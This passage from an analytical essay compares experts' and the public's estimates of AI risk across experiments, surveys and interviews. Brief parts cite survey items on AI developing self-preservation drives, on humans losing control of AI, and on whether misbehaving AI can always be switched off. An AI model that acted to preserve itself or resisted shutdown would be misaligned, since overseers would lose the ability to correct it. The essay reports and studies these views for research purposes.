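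The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 6 to 7% of the scale's length. On a scale from 1 to 10, the effect was 0.31 points, about 3% of the length, and was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

These people may not have come to think disaster was more probable, because the question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm, and a person can believe AI is capable of something without expecting it to happen. Hoes and Gilardi recognised the problem after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood within ten years and about impact. But the regression results in their article report how the existential headlines affected perceived likelihood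 only for immediate harms, where they found no reliable change.

If the headlines had worked by putting people in a generally fearful mood, ratings of immediate AI harms should have risen too, as estimates did in Johnson and Tversky's study. Perceived capability to cause immediate harm did rise by 0.18 points in the first experiment, but the rise in the third was smaller and was not significant after the correction. So the headlines may have frightened people a little, or told some people about an argument they hadn't heard before.

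A stronger objection to voter alarmism is that participants thought existential harm was less likely than immediate harm, even after reading the frightening headlines. If people's estimates depended only on how frightening a topic is, we might expect them to rate existential harm as the most likely. But voters could rate it as less likely than misinformation and still overestimate existential harm by more. If the right figures were 2% for existential harm and 60% for widespread misinformation, voters who answered 20% and 65% would have the order right, but their estimate for existential harm would be ten times too high.

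Five headlines are also much less exposure than years of news and films. An event at Harvard University in March 2026 gave its audience more exposure than the headlines did. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed the same survey before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, if companies developed it largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band.

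| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority also rose, from 73% to 85%, and people became more confident in their estimates.

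Nobody measured fear, however, and the audience had spent an hour hearing arguments, so learning could explain the changes just as well. The pattern in the table fits either explanation, because people who knew little had more to learn and may also have been easier to frighten. There was no control group, and one of the two researchers gave the talk they were evaluating. Forty people who took the first survey skipped the second, and some of them may have done so because they didn't like the talk.

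If people overestimate AI risk because it is unfamiliar, newcomers should have given higher estimates before the event than people who knew the arguments well, but familiarity was not significantly related to the initial estimates. By the end, the newcomers' estimates had risen and the self-described experts' had fallen slightly, so something like a risk gap had opened within about an hour. But there were only ten self-described experts, two of whom changed their answers, and people who attend a lecture based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are probably unusual.

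The Chapman survey asks people how afraid they are of dozens of possible harms, not how likely they think each one is. In the 2026 results that Marketplace describes, AI harming the political process ranked third and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh, both above cyberterrorism. According to pressetext's *Immer mehr Amerikaner fürchten sich vor KI*, this was the first time that fears about AI had reached the top ten. A year earlier, cyberterrorism ranked fourth, with 55.9% of people afraid or very afraid of it, according to Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025).

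These rankings are hard to reconcile with the idea that people mainly fear vivid, violent events. Damage to the political process or the economy is gradual and abstract, yet it ranked above an item with "terrorism" in its name. In *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI* (Tangermann, 2026), one of the Chapman researchers also noted that fewer Americans had listed terrorist attacks among their fears. Perhaps AI itself has become an emotive topic, so that almost any harm sounds worse when AI causes it. That would be a different kind of alarm from the one Gruetzemacher and colleagues had in mind when they mentioned terrorism.

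AI's rise in the ranking may partly come from changes to the questionnaire. Chapman University's alphabetical list for 2025 has only one entry under "Artificial Intelligence", about AI replacing people at work, so the items on politics and the economy may have been new in 2026. Small differences can also move an item many places, since only about six percentage points separated second place from tenth in 2025. Someone can be very afraid of an event they think is unlikely, so the survey provides some evidence about Americans' priorities but almost none about whether they overestimate probabilities.

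### Whether dread is a mistake

Many researchers object to treating dread as an error. A motorcyclist may accept a one in 10,000 chance of dying on the road each year but refuse the same chance of dying from a factory's emissions. She is not miscalculating when she treats the two differently, because she chose the first risk and benefits from it, while somebody else imposed the second on her.

People's views on military AI suggest that they also care about control and distinguish between uses. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI. Support was lower for lethal uses than for non-lethal ones, fell as automation increased, and was lowest in every country for fully autonomous lethal force. If people dreaded all AI, they would presumably have rejected all six uses. Surprisingly, people who saw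 more risk in AI were more supportive of its military use, perhaps because they thought their country needed it.

Some of what looks like probability neglect can also be sensible. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how commentators discuss risk, answers critics who regard talk of AI extinction as fearmongering. It argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. A 1% chance of a million deaths and a certainty of 10,000 deaths both amount to 10,000 expected deaths, so a voter who gives them equal priority is taking probability into account.

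The objection works for impact and priorities, but not for likelihood. Disliking involuntary harm gives a voter no reason to think it will happen more often. It can't justify the 20% estimate of being caught up in a terrorist attack or the part of the 2023 gap that concerns likelihood, unless people misread the question. Emotion may still help people judge likelihood in some cases. Fischhoff holds that emotions "can both confound and support our cognition", and that they reflect beliefs as well as affecting them. A voter may be afraid of AI because she has concluded it is dangerous. So if a survey finds that the most frightened people give the highest estimates, that doesn't show that fear raised those estimates.

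Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist, doubted that dread explains as much as Slovic's work suggested. Slovic's strong correlations came mostly from averages. Averaging 100 people's ratings of each hazard removes the differences between people, so dread and perceived risk can correlate strongly across hazards even when one person's dread poorly predicts how risky that person thinks a hazard is. In *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000), Sjöberg estimated that characteristics such as dread and novelty explained only about a fifth of the variation in individuals' ratings. He also suspected that people may dread a hazard because they think it is risky, rather than the other way round.

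Sjöberg's 2002 article, *The Allegedly Simple Structure of Experts' Risk Perception*, disputed the common view that experts, unlike the public, judge risk only by the number of deaths. That view relied heavily on the 15 experts in the 1985 study, who could hardly have been experts on all 30 hazards they rated. When Sjöberg studied nuclear waste specialists, they saw much less risk than the public did, but their ratings correlated with much the same characteristics of the hazard. In their review, Rowe and Wright also found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public. They noted that the experts and lay people in the more recent studies also differed in social and demographic characteristics known to affect such judgements.

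If Sjöberg and Rowe and Wright are right, the voter alarmism explanation has a problem besides the question of values. Frightening topics widen the gap only if they raise voters' estimates more than experts', so people who believe alarm explains the gap have to show that AI experts are less susceptible to it, perhaps because they are used to the subject. The Harvard figures suggest that experts are less susceptible, but they are very weak evidence because they include only ten self-described experts.

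Fear can still distort probability estimates. Lerner and colleagues showed this with a national sample and a direct question, and neither Sjöberg's criticisms nor the argument about values accounts for their result. Researchers haven't shown that fear has raised the public's probability estimates for AI, or by how much. The AI experiments found small changes in perceived capability, and the changes produced by the Harvard event could equally have come from learning.

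### What the account predicts

If fear explains the gap, experts' and voters' likelihood estimates should differ most on the harms that people find most frightening. As with self-interest, researchers would have to decide in advance which scenarios count as frightening, ideally by asking a separate group of people to rate how frightening each one is.

Comparing estimates for AI-assisted terrorism and biased hiring software would help distinguish voter alarmism from expert minimisation. Alarmism predicts a wider gap between voters and experts on terrorism, because it is more frightening, while minimisation predicts a wider gap on hiring software, where developers are more to blame. Losing control of an advanced AI system is a less useful test because it is frightening and would also reflect badly on developers, so both explanations predict a wide gap. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age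 Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans, but measuring the gap would also require experts' answers to the same questions.

Neutral wording should also shrink the gap. Researchers could ask some voters and experts how likely it is that terrorists will use AI to cause an outbreak that kills 1,000 people, and ask others how likely it is that anyone will. The second event includes the first, so its probability can't be lower. If voters gave the terrorist version a higher figure, as people did with flight insurance, and experts did so less often, that would be good evidence of voter alarmism. If rewording changed voters' and experts' estimates equally, emotive language might be raising both without explaining the gap.

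Deliberation should have a similar effect, because people who have time to weigh evidence can correct a first reaction. At Harvard, an hour of discussion raised estimates, but the main speaker was an advocate and the audience was already worried. A fairer test would take a random sample of voters, give them evidence from people who disagree about AI, and ask for their estimates again a few weeks later, once any fear from the sessions had faded. If voter alarmism explains the gap, the estimates should fall towards the experts'. If they didn't change, it would be hard to blame fear. A fall would be harder to interpret, since participants might have deferred to the experts who briefed them.

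## Where experts and the public differ, topic by topic

The gap in risk estimates should be widest on frightening harms if voter alarmism explains it, and widest on harms people would blame on developers if experts are playing down the risks. Several research teams have asked experts and the public about the same list of AI topics, so we can check where they differ most.

### The 18 scenarios of 2023

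Nobody has asked an independent group to rate how frightening the scenarios in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* are, or who would deserve the blame for them. The sorting below is therefore a judgement based on the wording of the questions, and a few scenarios could reasonably go in a different category.

| | People would mostly blame developers | People would mostly blame others |
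|---|---|---|
| More frightening | Fatal failure of a safety system, rule by AI, collapse of civilisation, extinction | Terrorist attack with a biological or chemical weapon, terrorist attack with AI weapons, major cyberattacks, war between the United States and China |
| Less frightening | Monopolies, biased decisions, loss of privacy, extreme income inequality, loss of reliable knowledge, energy use | Disrupted labour markets, financial meltdown, information warfare, a shift of power to authoritarian states |

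An unusually wide gap on the harms at the top right would therefore support the alarmism explanation, while an unusually wide gap on the harms at the bottom left would support the minimisation explanation.

The results fit alarmism better. Voters rated the risks higher than experts did overall, and the gap was wider for the misuse class, which consists of the two terrorist attacks and the cyberattacks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report no such extra gap for the economic or ethical classes, which include monopolies, bias, privacy and inequality. Voters may still have rated those harms higher than experts did, but the gap doesn't seem to have been unusually large for the harms most embarrassing to developers.

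The evidence for an extra gap on misuse is stronger for impact than for likelihood. The extra gap on likelihood was 0.319 with a standard error of 0.145, so plausible values range from almost nothing (0.03) to 0.60. For impact, they range from about 0.38 to 0.81. Voters were therefore clearly more troubled than experts by the thought of an AI-assisted terrorist attack. They may also have been a little more inclined to expect one, and only that difference could be a mistake about probability.

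Existential risks had the largest extra gap on likelihood, 0.656, but both accounts predict a wide gap there. It is also unclear whether the gap on existential risk was wider than the one on misuse. If the two estimates are independent, they differ by about 0.34 with a standard error of about 0.22, so the difference could be due to chance.

The gap on existential risk might come from uncertainty. Both groups rated these harms as much less likely than the others, and people who have no idea how likely something is may set the slider near the middle. Suppose experts put a harm at 10%, four in five voters agree with them, and the fifth answers 50% because they don't know. The voters' average would be 18%. If the same thing happened with a harm that experts put at 50%, there would be no gap, and at 70% the voters' average would be lower than the experts'. Uncertainty could therefore produce a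 risk gap that is widest on the least likely harms, even if voters aren't alarmed and experts aren't minimising the risk.

### Seventy-one scenarios in Germany

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) covered far more topics. It compared survey responses from 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, about two thirds of whom were from Germany. To count as an expert, a person needed more than a year's experience in the field and at least basic knowledge of AI by their own account. *AI & Society* later published the study as *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026), but the figures here come from the earlier version.

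Participants read short statements about what AI would do or be in ten years, such as "creates many jobs" or "destroys humanity". They rated how likely each one was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be good or bad overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100. They also asked about risk to society, but left those answers out of the analysis because they closely correlated with the answers about personal risk.

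On average, experts rated the scenarios as more likely (25 versus 13) and less risky (19 versus 35) than the public did. But the differences varied widely by topic, and some harms worried experts more than the public.

| In ten years, AI… | Likelihood, experts | Likelihood, public | Personal risk, experts | Personal risk, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | 31 | 42 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 | 44 | 57 |
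| is misused by criminals | 91 | 68 | 78 | 68 |
| determines warfare | 40 | 24 | 72 | 66 |
| prefers certain groups of people | 67 | 13 | 62 | 38 |
| is influenced by an elite | 52 | 28 | 57 | 45 |
| decides on hiring, promotions and terminations | 55 | 25 | 56 | 58 |
| destroys many jobs | 57 | 46 | 46 | 49 |

Each person rated only 15 of the 71 scenarios, so about 25 experts and 230 members of the public rated each one. With so few experts, a difference of less than about 25 points on a single scenario could easily be due to chance. The table therefore shows that experts thought biased AI was much more likely than the public did, and the destruction of humanity much less likely, but it doesn't firmly establish that they saw more risk in criminal misuse.

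The result for bias counts against the idea that experts minimise risk. If experts protected their profession by playing down its faults, they should have rated AI that "prefers certain groups of people" as less likely than the public did, but they rated it 54 points more likely. A defender of the account could reply that bias is too well documented for a researcher to deny, so self-interest would show up on disputed harms instead. The experts were also academics, who may blame bias and elite influence on large companies. Both replies are reasonable, but they leave fewer harms that could be used to test the account.

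Alarmism is no better at explaining the ratings for crime. Criminal misuse is vivid and frightening, yet the public rated it as no more likely or risky than experts did. Brauner and colleagues didn't ask about terrorism, so the public might have given higher ratings to a scenario that named terrorists.

In the German data, the public's answers were generally less extreme than the experts'. Across the 71 scenarios, the average likelihood ratings had a standard deviation of about 39 points among experts and about 29 among the public. Experts rated the destruction of humanity at −76 and the public rated it at −20. A linear regression predicting the public's ratings from the experts' gives about −43 for that scenario. By this estimate, 33 points of the 56-point gap reflect the public's generally milder answers, and the other 23 are specific to the topic.

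Fear of extinction could account for those 23 points, but the public's ratings were nearly 40 points above the line for AI causing personal loneliness, learning faster than humans and driving cars, which are all much less frightening. Fear is therefore unlikely to explain why the public expects these things more than experts do.

### Disagreement about benefits

A clearer pattern appears if we sort the 71 scenarios by how good or bad the public thought they would be. The public rated 16 of them at −40 or lower overall and another 16 above zero. These are the simple averages for each set:

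| Scenarios | Likelihood, experts | Likelihood, public | Personal risk, experts | Personal risk, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 that the public disliked most | 15 | 16 | 49 | 54 |
| 39 in between | 20 | 9 | 19 | 36 |
| 16 that the public rated as good | 46 | 19 | −8 | 12 |

Experts and the public gave similar ratings to the worst scenarios. Their risk ratings differed by only 5 points on these scenarios, compared with 20 points on those the public considered good. Their likelihood ratings for the worst scenarios were similar partly because the public's higher estimates for extinction and loss of control cancelled out the experts' higher estimates for scenarios such as criminal misuse and automated hiring. But the overall difference in risk ratings clearly doesn't come mainly from frightening harms.

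Some ratings are hard to understand as judgements about the scenario itself. The public rated the personal risk of AI that "creates many jobs" at 29, while experts rated it at −21. People may have doubted that AI would create many jobs, expected the jobs to be bad, or just been expressing distrust of AI.

British data show a similar pattern. For their 2024 survey of AI researchers, O'Donovan and colleagues reused questions from a 2023 poll by the UK's Office for National Statistics. When asked to pick ways AI could harm people's lives, researchers and the British public had the same top three: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, which does not suggest widespread alarm. Researchers' fourth choice was reduced social interaction.

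The researchers and the public differed sharply on AI's benefits. Less than 1% of the researchers said AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. About 87% of researchers thought the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks, compared with 57% of the public, while 9% of researchers and 28% of the public thought the risks were greater.

The agreement on harms shows that the two groups had similar priorities, but not that they would have given similar likelihoods. Respondents ticked harms that AI *could* cause, so a researcher who thought cybercrime unlikely but possible and a voter who thought it inevitable would have ticked the same box. O'Donovan and colleagues also caution against reading the comparison too precisely, because the researchers came from many countries and the public only from Britain. However, they found no substantial divergence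 between British researchers and the rest.

Another study used a statistical method that sorts people into types according to how much risk and benefit they see in AI. As O'Donovan and colleagues summarise it, Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) compared 2,352 AI scientists with members of the public and found the following:

| Type | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
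| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

If the sceptics are people who see high risks and few benefits, as the label suggests, then 50% of the scientists and 47% of the public see high risks (the sceptics plus the ambivalent group). The gap is much larger for high benefits, which 62% of the scientists but only 26% of the public see (the positive group plus the ambivalent group). On this reading, the most common type of AI scientist sees both high risks and high benefits.

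In the United States, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024 and published the results in April 2025. It found that 73% of the experts and 23% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs. 74% of the experts and 17% of the public thought AI was very likely to make people more productive. Both groups wanted more regulation, as O'Donovan and colleagues note, which suggests that the experts still cared about the risks despite their optimism.

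Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, found experts much gloomier than Pew's. In 2025 they surveyed 76 AI practitioners from academia and industry and 212 members of the public, mostly in Europe. In the survey, 51% of practitioners and 77% of the public thought AI's long-term impact on society would be negative. Only 33% of practitioners expected a positive impact, compared with 56% of Pew's experts. Here too the two groups ranked the areas of harm similarly, and they viewed unreliable information most negatively. But 56% of the public couldn't name any listed area in which AI was a net benefit, compared with 21% of practitioners. Practitioners were roughly two to four times as likely as the public to see a benefit in areas such as healthcare, education and research.

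The sample is small and far from random. Loakman and Lin recruited through university mailing lists, social media and a website where people fill in each other's surveys, and 30% of their public respondents worked in technology outside AI. Still, half of the experts described AI's effects on society as bad, which is striking because their careers depend on it. Loakman and Lin suggest that some of them stay in the field to steer it in a better direction. If self-interest strongly suppressed experts' worries, we would expect fewer of them to answer this way, even anonymously.

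### If the argument is really about benefits

People can disagree about AI policy even when they agree about the risks of AI. If an expert and a voter both expect AI's harms to reduce social welfare by 40 units, but the expert expects gains of 60 and the voter expects gains of 20, the expert will want to press ahead and the voter will want to slow down. Different expectations about benefits may explain some of the disagreement over the pace of development in the 2023 survey, but the survey had no questions about benefits, so we can't tell how much.

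A disagreement about benefits would also change what each account needs to explain. Calming people's fears of terrorism would do little for someone who complains that AI hasn't done anything for them. That person may be right, because the gains from AI may not be shared equally. A translator who has lost work could be right to report no benefits even if a well-paid researcher with a coding assistant is right to report large ones.

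Accurate estimates of harm would not clear experts of bias. Researchers have to promise benefits whenever they apply for a grant or raise money, but they are much less often asked to deny a harm, so self-interest might mainly lead them to exaggerate benefits. An expert could judge the chance of a cyberattack honestly and accurately and still be far too optimistic about AI's effect on healthcare.

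Brauner and colleagues measured how much risk and benefit each count towards people's overall opinion. They fitted one equation to the experts' answers and another to the public's. With all ratings on the scale from −100 to +100, the equations are:

experts' overall value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

public's overall value = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

A one-point change in the benefit rating affected experts' overall opinion about 3.2 times as much as a one-point change in the risk rating, compared with about twice as much for the public. The public's lower overall opinion is explained by its ratings, mostly of benefit, and not by the greater sensitivity to risk that Brauner and colleagues stress. On average, the public rated risk at 35 and benefit at −5. With those ratings, the experts' equation gives an overall opinion of about −20, which is almost exactly the public's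 actual average and far below the experts' −4. Lower benefit ratings account for about 13 points of that 16-point drop, and higher risk ratings account for about 3. With the public's equation, benefit ratings still account for more than 70% of the combined effect.

The equations describe which ratings go together but can't show which came first. Someone might form an opinion of AI by weighing its risks and benefits, or start with the opinion and choose ratings to match.

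### How liking or disliking AI could move both ratings

People tend to rate a technology they consider useful as safe and one they consider risky as useless, even though useful things are often dangerous. Brauner and colleagues cite 1994 research by Alhakami and Slovic on this pattern and suggest that people do this because they want their beliefs to be consistent. A voter who dislikes AI, perhaps because a chatbot wouldn't let her speak to a human, could then rate its benefits low and its risks high on topics she has never thought about.

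In the German data, the correlation between a person's average risk and benefit ratings was −0.64 among the public and −0.30 among experts. Squared, these correlations mean that the two ratings shared about 41% of their variation among the public and 9% among experts. A habit of choosing high numbers can't explain this, because it would push both ratings up and make the correlation positive. Members of the public seem to have relied more on a single overall attitude, while experts were more willing to call something both useful and risky. The large group of ambivalent scientists in Bao, Calice and Brossard's study fits this pattern well.

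Gruetzemacher and colleagues found something similar among US voters. They looked for sets of scenarios whose ratings correlated above 0.5. Experts and voters both linked closely related harms. For example, impact ratings for rule by AI and the collapse of civilisation correlated at 0.81 among experts and 0.74 among voters. But voters also linked the likelihoods of less similar harms, such as financial meltdown and terrorist misuse, which experts mostly treated as separate.

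A general dislike of AI would produce these correlations, but so would a sensible belief that AI will become very powerful within ten years. Someone who believes that has reason to raise their estimates for financial crashes, terrorism and rule by AI. Voters who habitually push sliders to the right would also produce the same correlations, because these questions were all about harms.

If overall attitudes do shape the ratings, comparing topics is a weaker test of both accounts. The test depends on self-interest lowering experts' estimates most for harms that embarrass them, such as bias and monopolies. But self-interest could instead make a researcher fond of AI in general and so lower her estimates for every harm, including terrorism. The risk gap would then be about the same on every topic. Similarly, a voter frightened by a film about killer robots might come to dislike AI as a whole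 and then give gloomy answers about job losses and privacy.

The item-by-item results count against narrow versions of the two explanations, in which experts defend themselves against particular accusations or voters overreact to particular frightening scenarios. They count much less against a broad version in which experts like AI too much or the public likes it too little. O'Donovan and colleagues note that earlier surveys on nanotechnology and synthetic biology also found that the public saw higher risks and lower benefits than scientists did. We would expect this pattern if scientists generally like the technologies they work on, whether or not films portray those technologies as frightening.

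### Other differences between topics

Topics differ in more than how frightening they are and who is to blame, and the questions about them differ too. In the 2023 survey, the likelihood question about bias mentioned both discrimination and inequality, but the impact question asked only about increases in social or income inequality. The scenario about authoritarian states ended by asking how much impact "losing an AI race" would have. An American voter would probably imagine the United States losing, but the experts came from around the world, and some may have imagined their own country winning. Almost everyone presumably rates the impact of extinction near the maximum, which leaves little room for a gap between experts and the public.

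Comparisons between surveys are even less reliable, and sometimes the gap reverses. The German public thought it more likely than experts did that AI would have its own consciousness in ten years (−11 against −52). But when Loakman and Lin asked whether AI is capable of thinking and being conscious, the public was more dismissive than practitioners, averaging 1.4 on a five-point scale against 2.2. The reversal may be entirely because the first question was about the future and the second about the present. Loakman and Lin's public respondents also seem to have had a low opinion of AI generally, which may have made them reluctant to say it can think or be conscious.

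Researchers benefit from free data, so their views on using other people's work to train AI should be a good test for self-interest. Loakman and Lin found that 31% of practitioners but only 4% of the public thought companies should be able to train on publicly available data without explicit consent, and they raise a possible conflict of interest. But O'Donovan and colleagues found that 47% of university researchers wanted companies to get explicit permission from creators, compared with 37% of the British public in an earlier poll. A quarter of the public in that poll answered "don't know". Among those with an opinion, about half of each group wanted explicit permission, so this comparison shows no sign of a conflict of interest.

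The researchers in the two surveys gave similar answers, since about a quarter of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents would have let companies use any public material. The public's answers differed much more. In Loakman and Lin's survey, 90% opposed training without consent, while in the British poll at most 75% could have opposed it, because the rest had no opinion. So the size of the gap on this topic depended largely on which members of the public answered and how the pollsters asked the question.

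Privacy is another harm that reflects badly on developers. In Imagining the Digital Future's *comparing general public views with expert opinions*, the public and a group of technology experts both named privacy as the area where AI was most likely to do more harm than good by 2040. Among the public, 66% expected a mostly negative effect on privacy, and 55% expected one on employment. The experts were not a scientific sample, so their agreement is only weak evidence that experts don't avoid the subject.

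The clearest differences in each direction were on bias, which German experts rated as more likely than the public did, and extinction, which they rated as less likely. These two gaps would be hard to compare even if the surveys were perfect, because the evidence for the two harms differs. Researchers have documented many cases of biased AI, so an expert who has read about them has good grounds, which most of the public lacks, for a high estimate. There are no cases of AI-caused extinction to learn from, so an expert's low estimate has to rest on theory and on experience with current systems. The experts may have known more about bias, and the public may have been guessing about both.

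## Differences among experts by employer and stake

Researchers in companies and universities read many of the same papers, so comparing the two groups avoids some of the problems of comparing experts with the public. If self-interest lowers estimates of AI risk, the researchers with the most at stake should give the lowest estimates, much as toxicologists in industry tended to see less danger in chemicals than those in universities.

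### Company and university researchers

O'Donovan and colleagues expected researchers' worries to vary by employer, because firms, universities and public bodies offer different incentives. In their 2024 survey, researchers in firms were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. This fits the view that experts minimise the risks, but their answers also depend on how worried they think the public is. Two researchers who both put the chance of some disaster at 10% could still answer differently if one thinks the public's figure is 15% and the other thinks it is 50%.

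Similar shares of researchers in every sector thought that most people don't understand AI's potential risks and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them. The company researchers therefore don't seem to have had a lower opinion of the public's knowledge than the others did.

When asked what one thing worried them most about AI, about 2% of researchers in universities and research organisations named environmental harm, while almost nobody in firms did. Self-interest could explain the difference, since AI companies build the data centres. Self-selection could too, because people who worry most about the climate may not want to work for one. Only about 48 of the 3,718 answers mentioned environmental harm. O'Donovan and colleagues counted worries about energy and water use separately and report no difference between sectors on those, although energy use is the harm most directly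 traceable to the companies.

AI companies also cause job losses, but for this harm the difference went the other way. About 9% of researchers in firms named jobs as their main worry, compared with 7% in universities. At most about 850 of the answers came from outside universities, and with groups of that size a two-point difference would occur by chance at least one time in twenty. The figures therefore don't show that company researchers worry more about jobs, but they give no sign that company researchers avoid the subject.

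Company researchers were also more likely to name hype (7% against 4%). This category included people who thought others took AI's dangers too seriously, one of whom complained that people see AI as evil "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". Some of the worry about hype may therefore reflect a belief that the public worries too much, rather than self-criticism from companies, which produce much of the hype.

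Views on training data also varied little by employer. Among researchers, 43% in industry and 47% in universities thought companies should need creators' explicit permission to train AI on their work, a difference that was not significant. This is a policy preference, not an estimate of risk, but a strong bias in favour of one's employer should have affected it.

Researchers' views differed more by what they expected of AI than by who employed them. About half thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable. The survey didn't define AGI, which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Existential risk or loss of control was the main worry for 5% of researchers who thought AGI inevitable and 1% of those who didn't, while hype was the main worry for 2% and 10%, respectively. Those who thought AGI inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed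 as quickly as possible, so a researcher can be both more worried than his colleagues and more eager to proceed.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued in 1998 that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step removed. O'Donovan and colleagues drew on this idea, which predicts nearly the opposite of expert minimisation. If MacKenzie is right, the engineers who build AI systems should be less reassuring about them than researchers who only read about them.

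### Frontier companies and academia

Comparing "firms" with universities groups employees of small software companies with those of OpenAI. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) distinguishes frontier companies, defined as xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, from other firms. It reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five came from nonprofits or other firms.

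The interviews were about AI systems that do AI research. Some researchers think such systems could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which each AI system builds a better one faster than the last, until the process no longer needs people. Twenty of the 25 interviewees called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Those who expressed little concern were mostly academics. All the researchers at frontier companies had thought about the possibility and said they regularly discussed it at work, while many academics had given it little thought.

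Professors were not more worried than frontier employees, even though the employees have more money at stake. Financial stakes alone therefore don't explain the difference between the groups' estimates. The researchers in the interviews offered several other explanations.

One former frontier researcher pointed to the experience of people inside the companies, who had watched the systems improve for years and seen one argument after another for a slowdown turn out to be wrong. They may also have evidence that others lack, because companies test models before releasing them. Of the 25, 17 expected companies or governments to keep the most capable research systems increasingly to themselves.

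Researchers at the companies also mentioned a selection effect, in which "deep believers" in advanced AI often leave academia to join frontier companies. The more sceptical participants thought that dependence on investors gave the companies a reason to exaggerate what their systems could do. The interviewers didn't ask about more ordinary faults, such as bias and unreliability, which a company has no reason to exaggerate.

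Academics also have reputations and funding to protect. A PhD student said that anyone who raised an intelligence explosion in academic circles risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A frontier researcher thought academics feared losing funding if they talked about it. Managers at the companies, by contrast, encouraged such conversations. If these accounts are right, a professor's standing may depend on appearing calm, and experts could be playing down the risk more in universities than in the companies that sell AI. This could affect the gap in risk estimates, because surveys often recruit experts who have published academic papers.

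Culture, rather than self-interest, may explain some of the difference. A professor in the study described scepticism as part of academic life, and the field has a long record of broken promises. Participants who knew Chinese AI research described widespread doubt in China about an intelligence explosion, and one said that Chinese companies "just want to use AI to make some money". Those companies also have large commercial stakes in AI, so a stake alone doesn't seem to make people either alarmed or calm.

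The interviews are better evidence of why experts hold their views than of how common those views are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, of whom 25 agreed. The team found seven of the 25 through their research papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and ten through personal recommendations and contacts made in a training programme for AI alignment research. People who had never thought about the risk, or who thought it silly, probably had less reason to accept.

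### What experts know about AI safety

Experts may also disagree because some have never studied how AI could cause a catastrophe. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, who had published research or had at least a year of relevant experience. He asked how well they knew eight technical terms, four from ordinary machine learning and four from AI safety, and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

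Many experts knew little about the safety terms. Of all the experts, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, compared with 2% for logistic regression, a standard statistical method. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on.

The experts least familiar with AI safety terms were the least concerned. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. If so, an expert could underestimate the risk for reasons other than self-interest.

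The relationship is weak, though. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Familiarity with the alignment problem, the best known of the four safety terms, was not significantly related to it. Field reports correlations for three safety terms, and familiarity with any of them was not significantly related to whether people thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

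People can also understand an idea without knowing its name. Most of the experts didn't know the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop self-preservation drives, which is much the same idea.

Field also reported average agreement by profession, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
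|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
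| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

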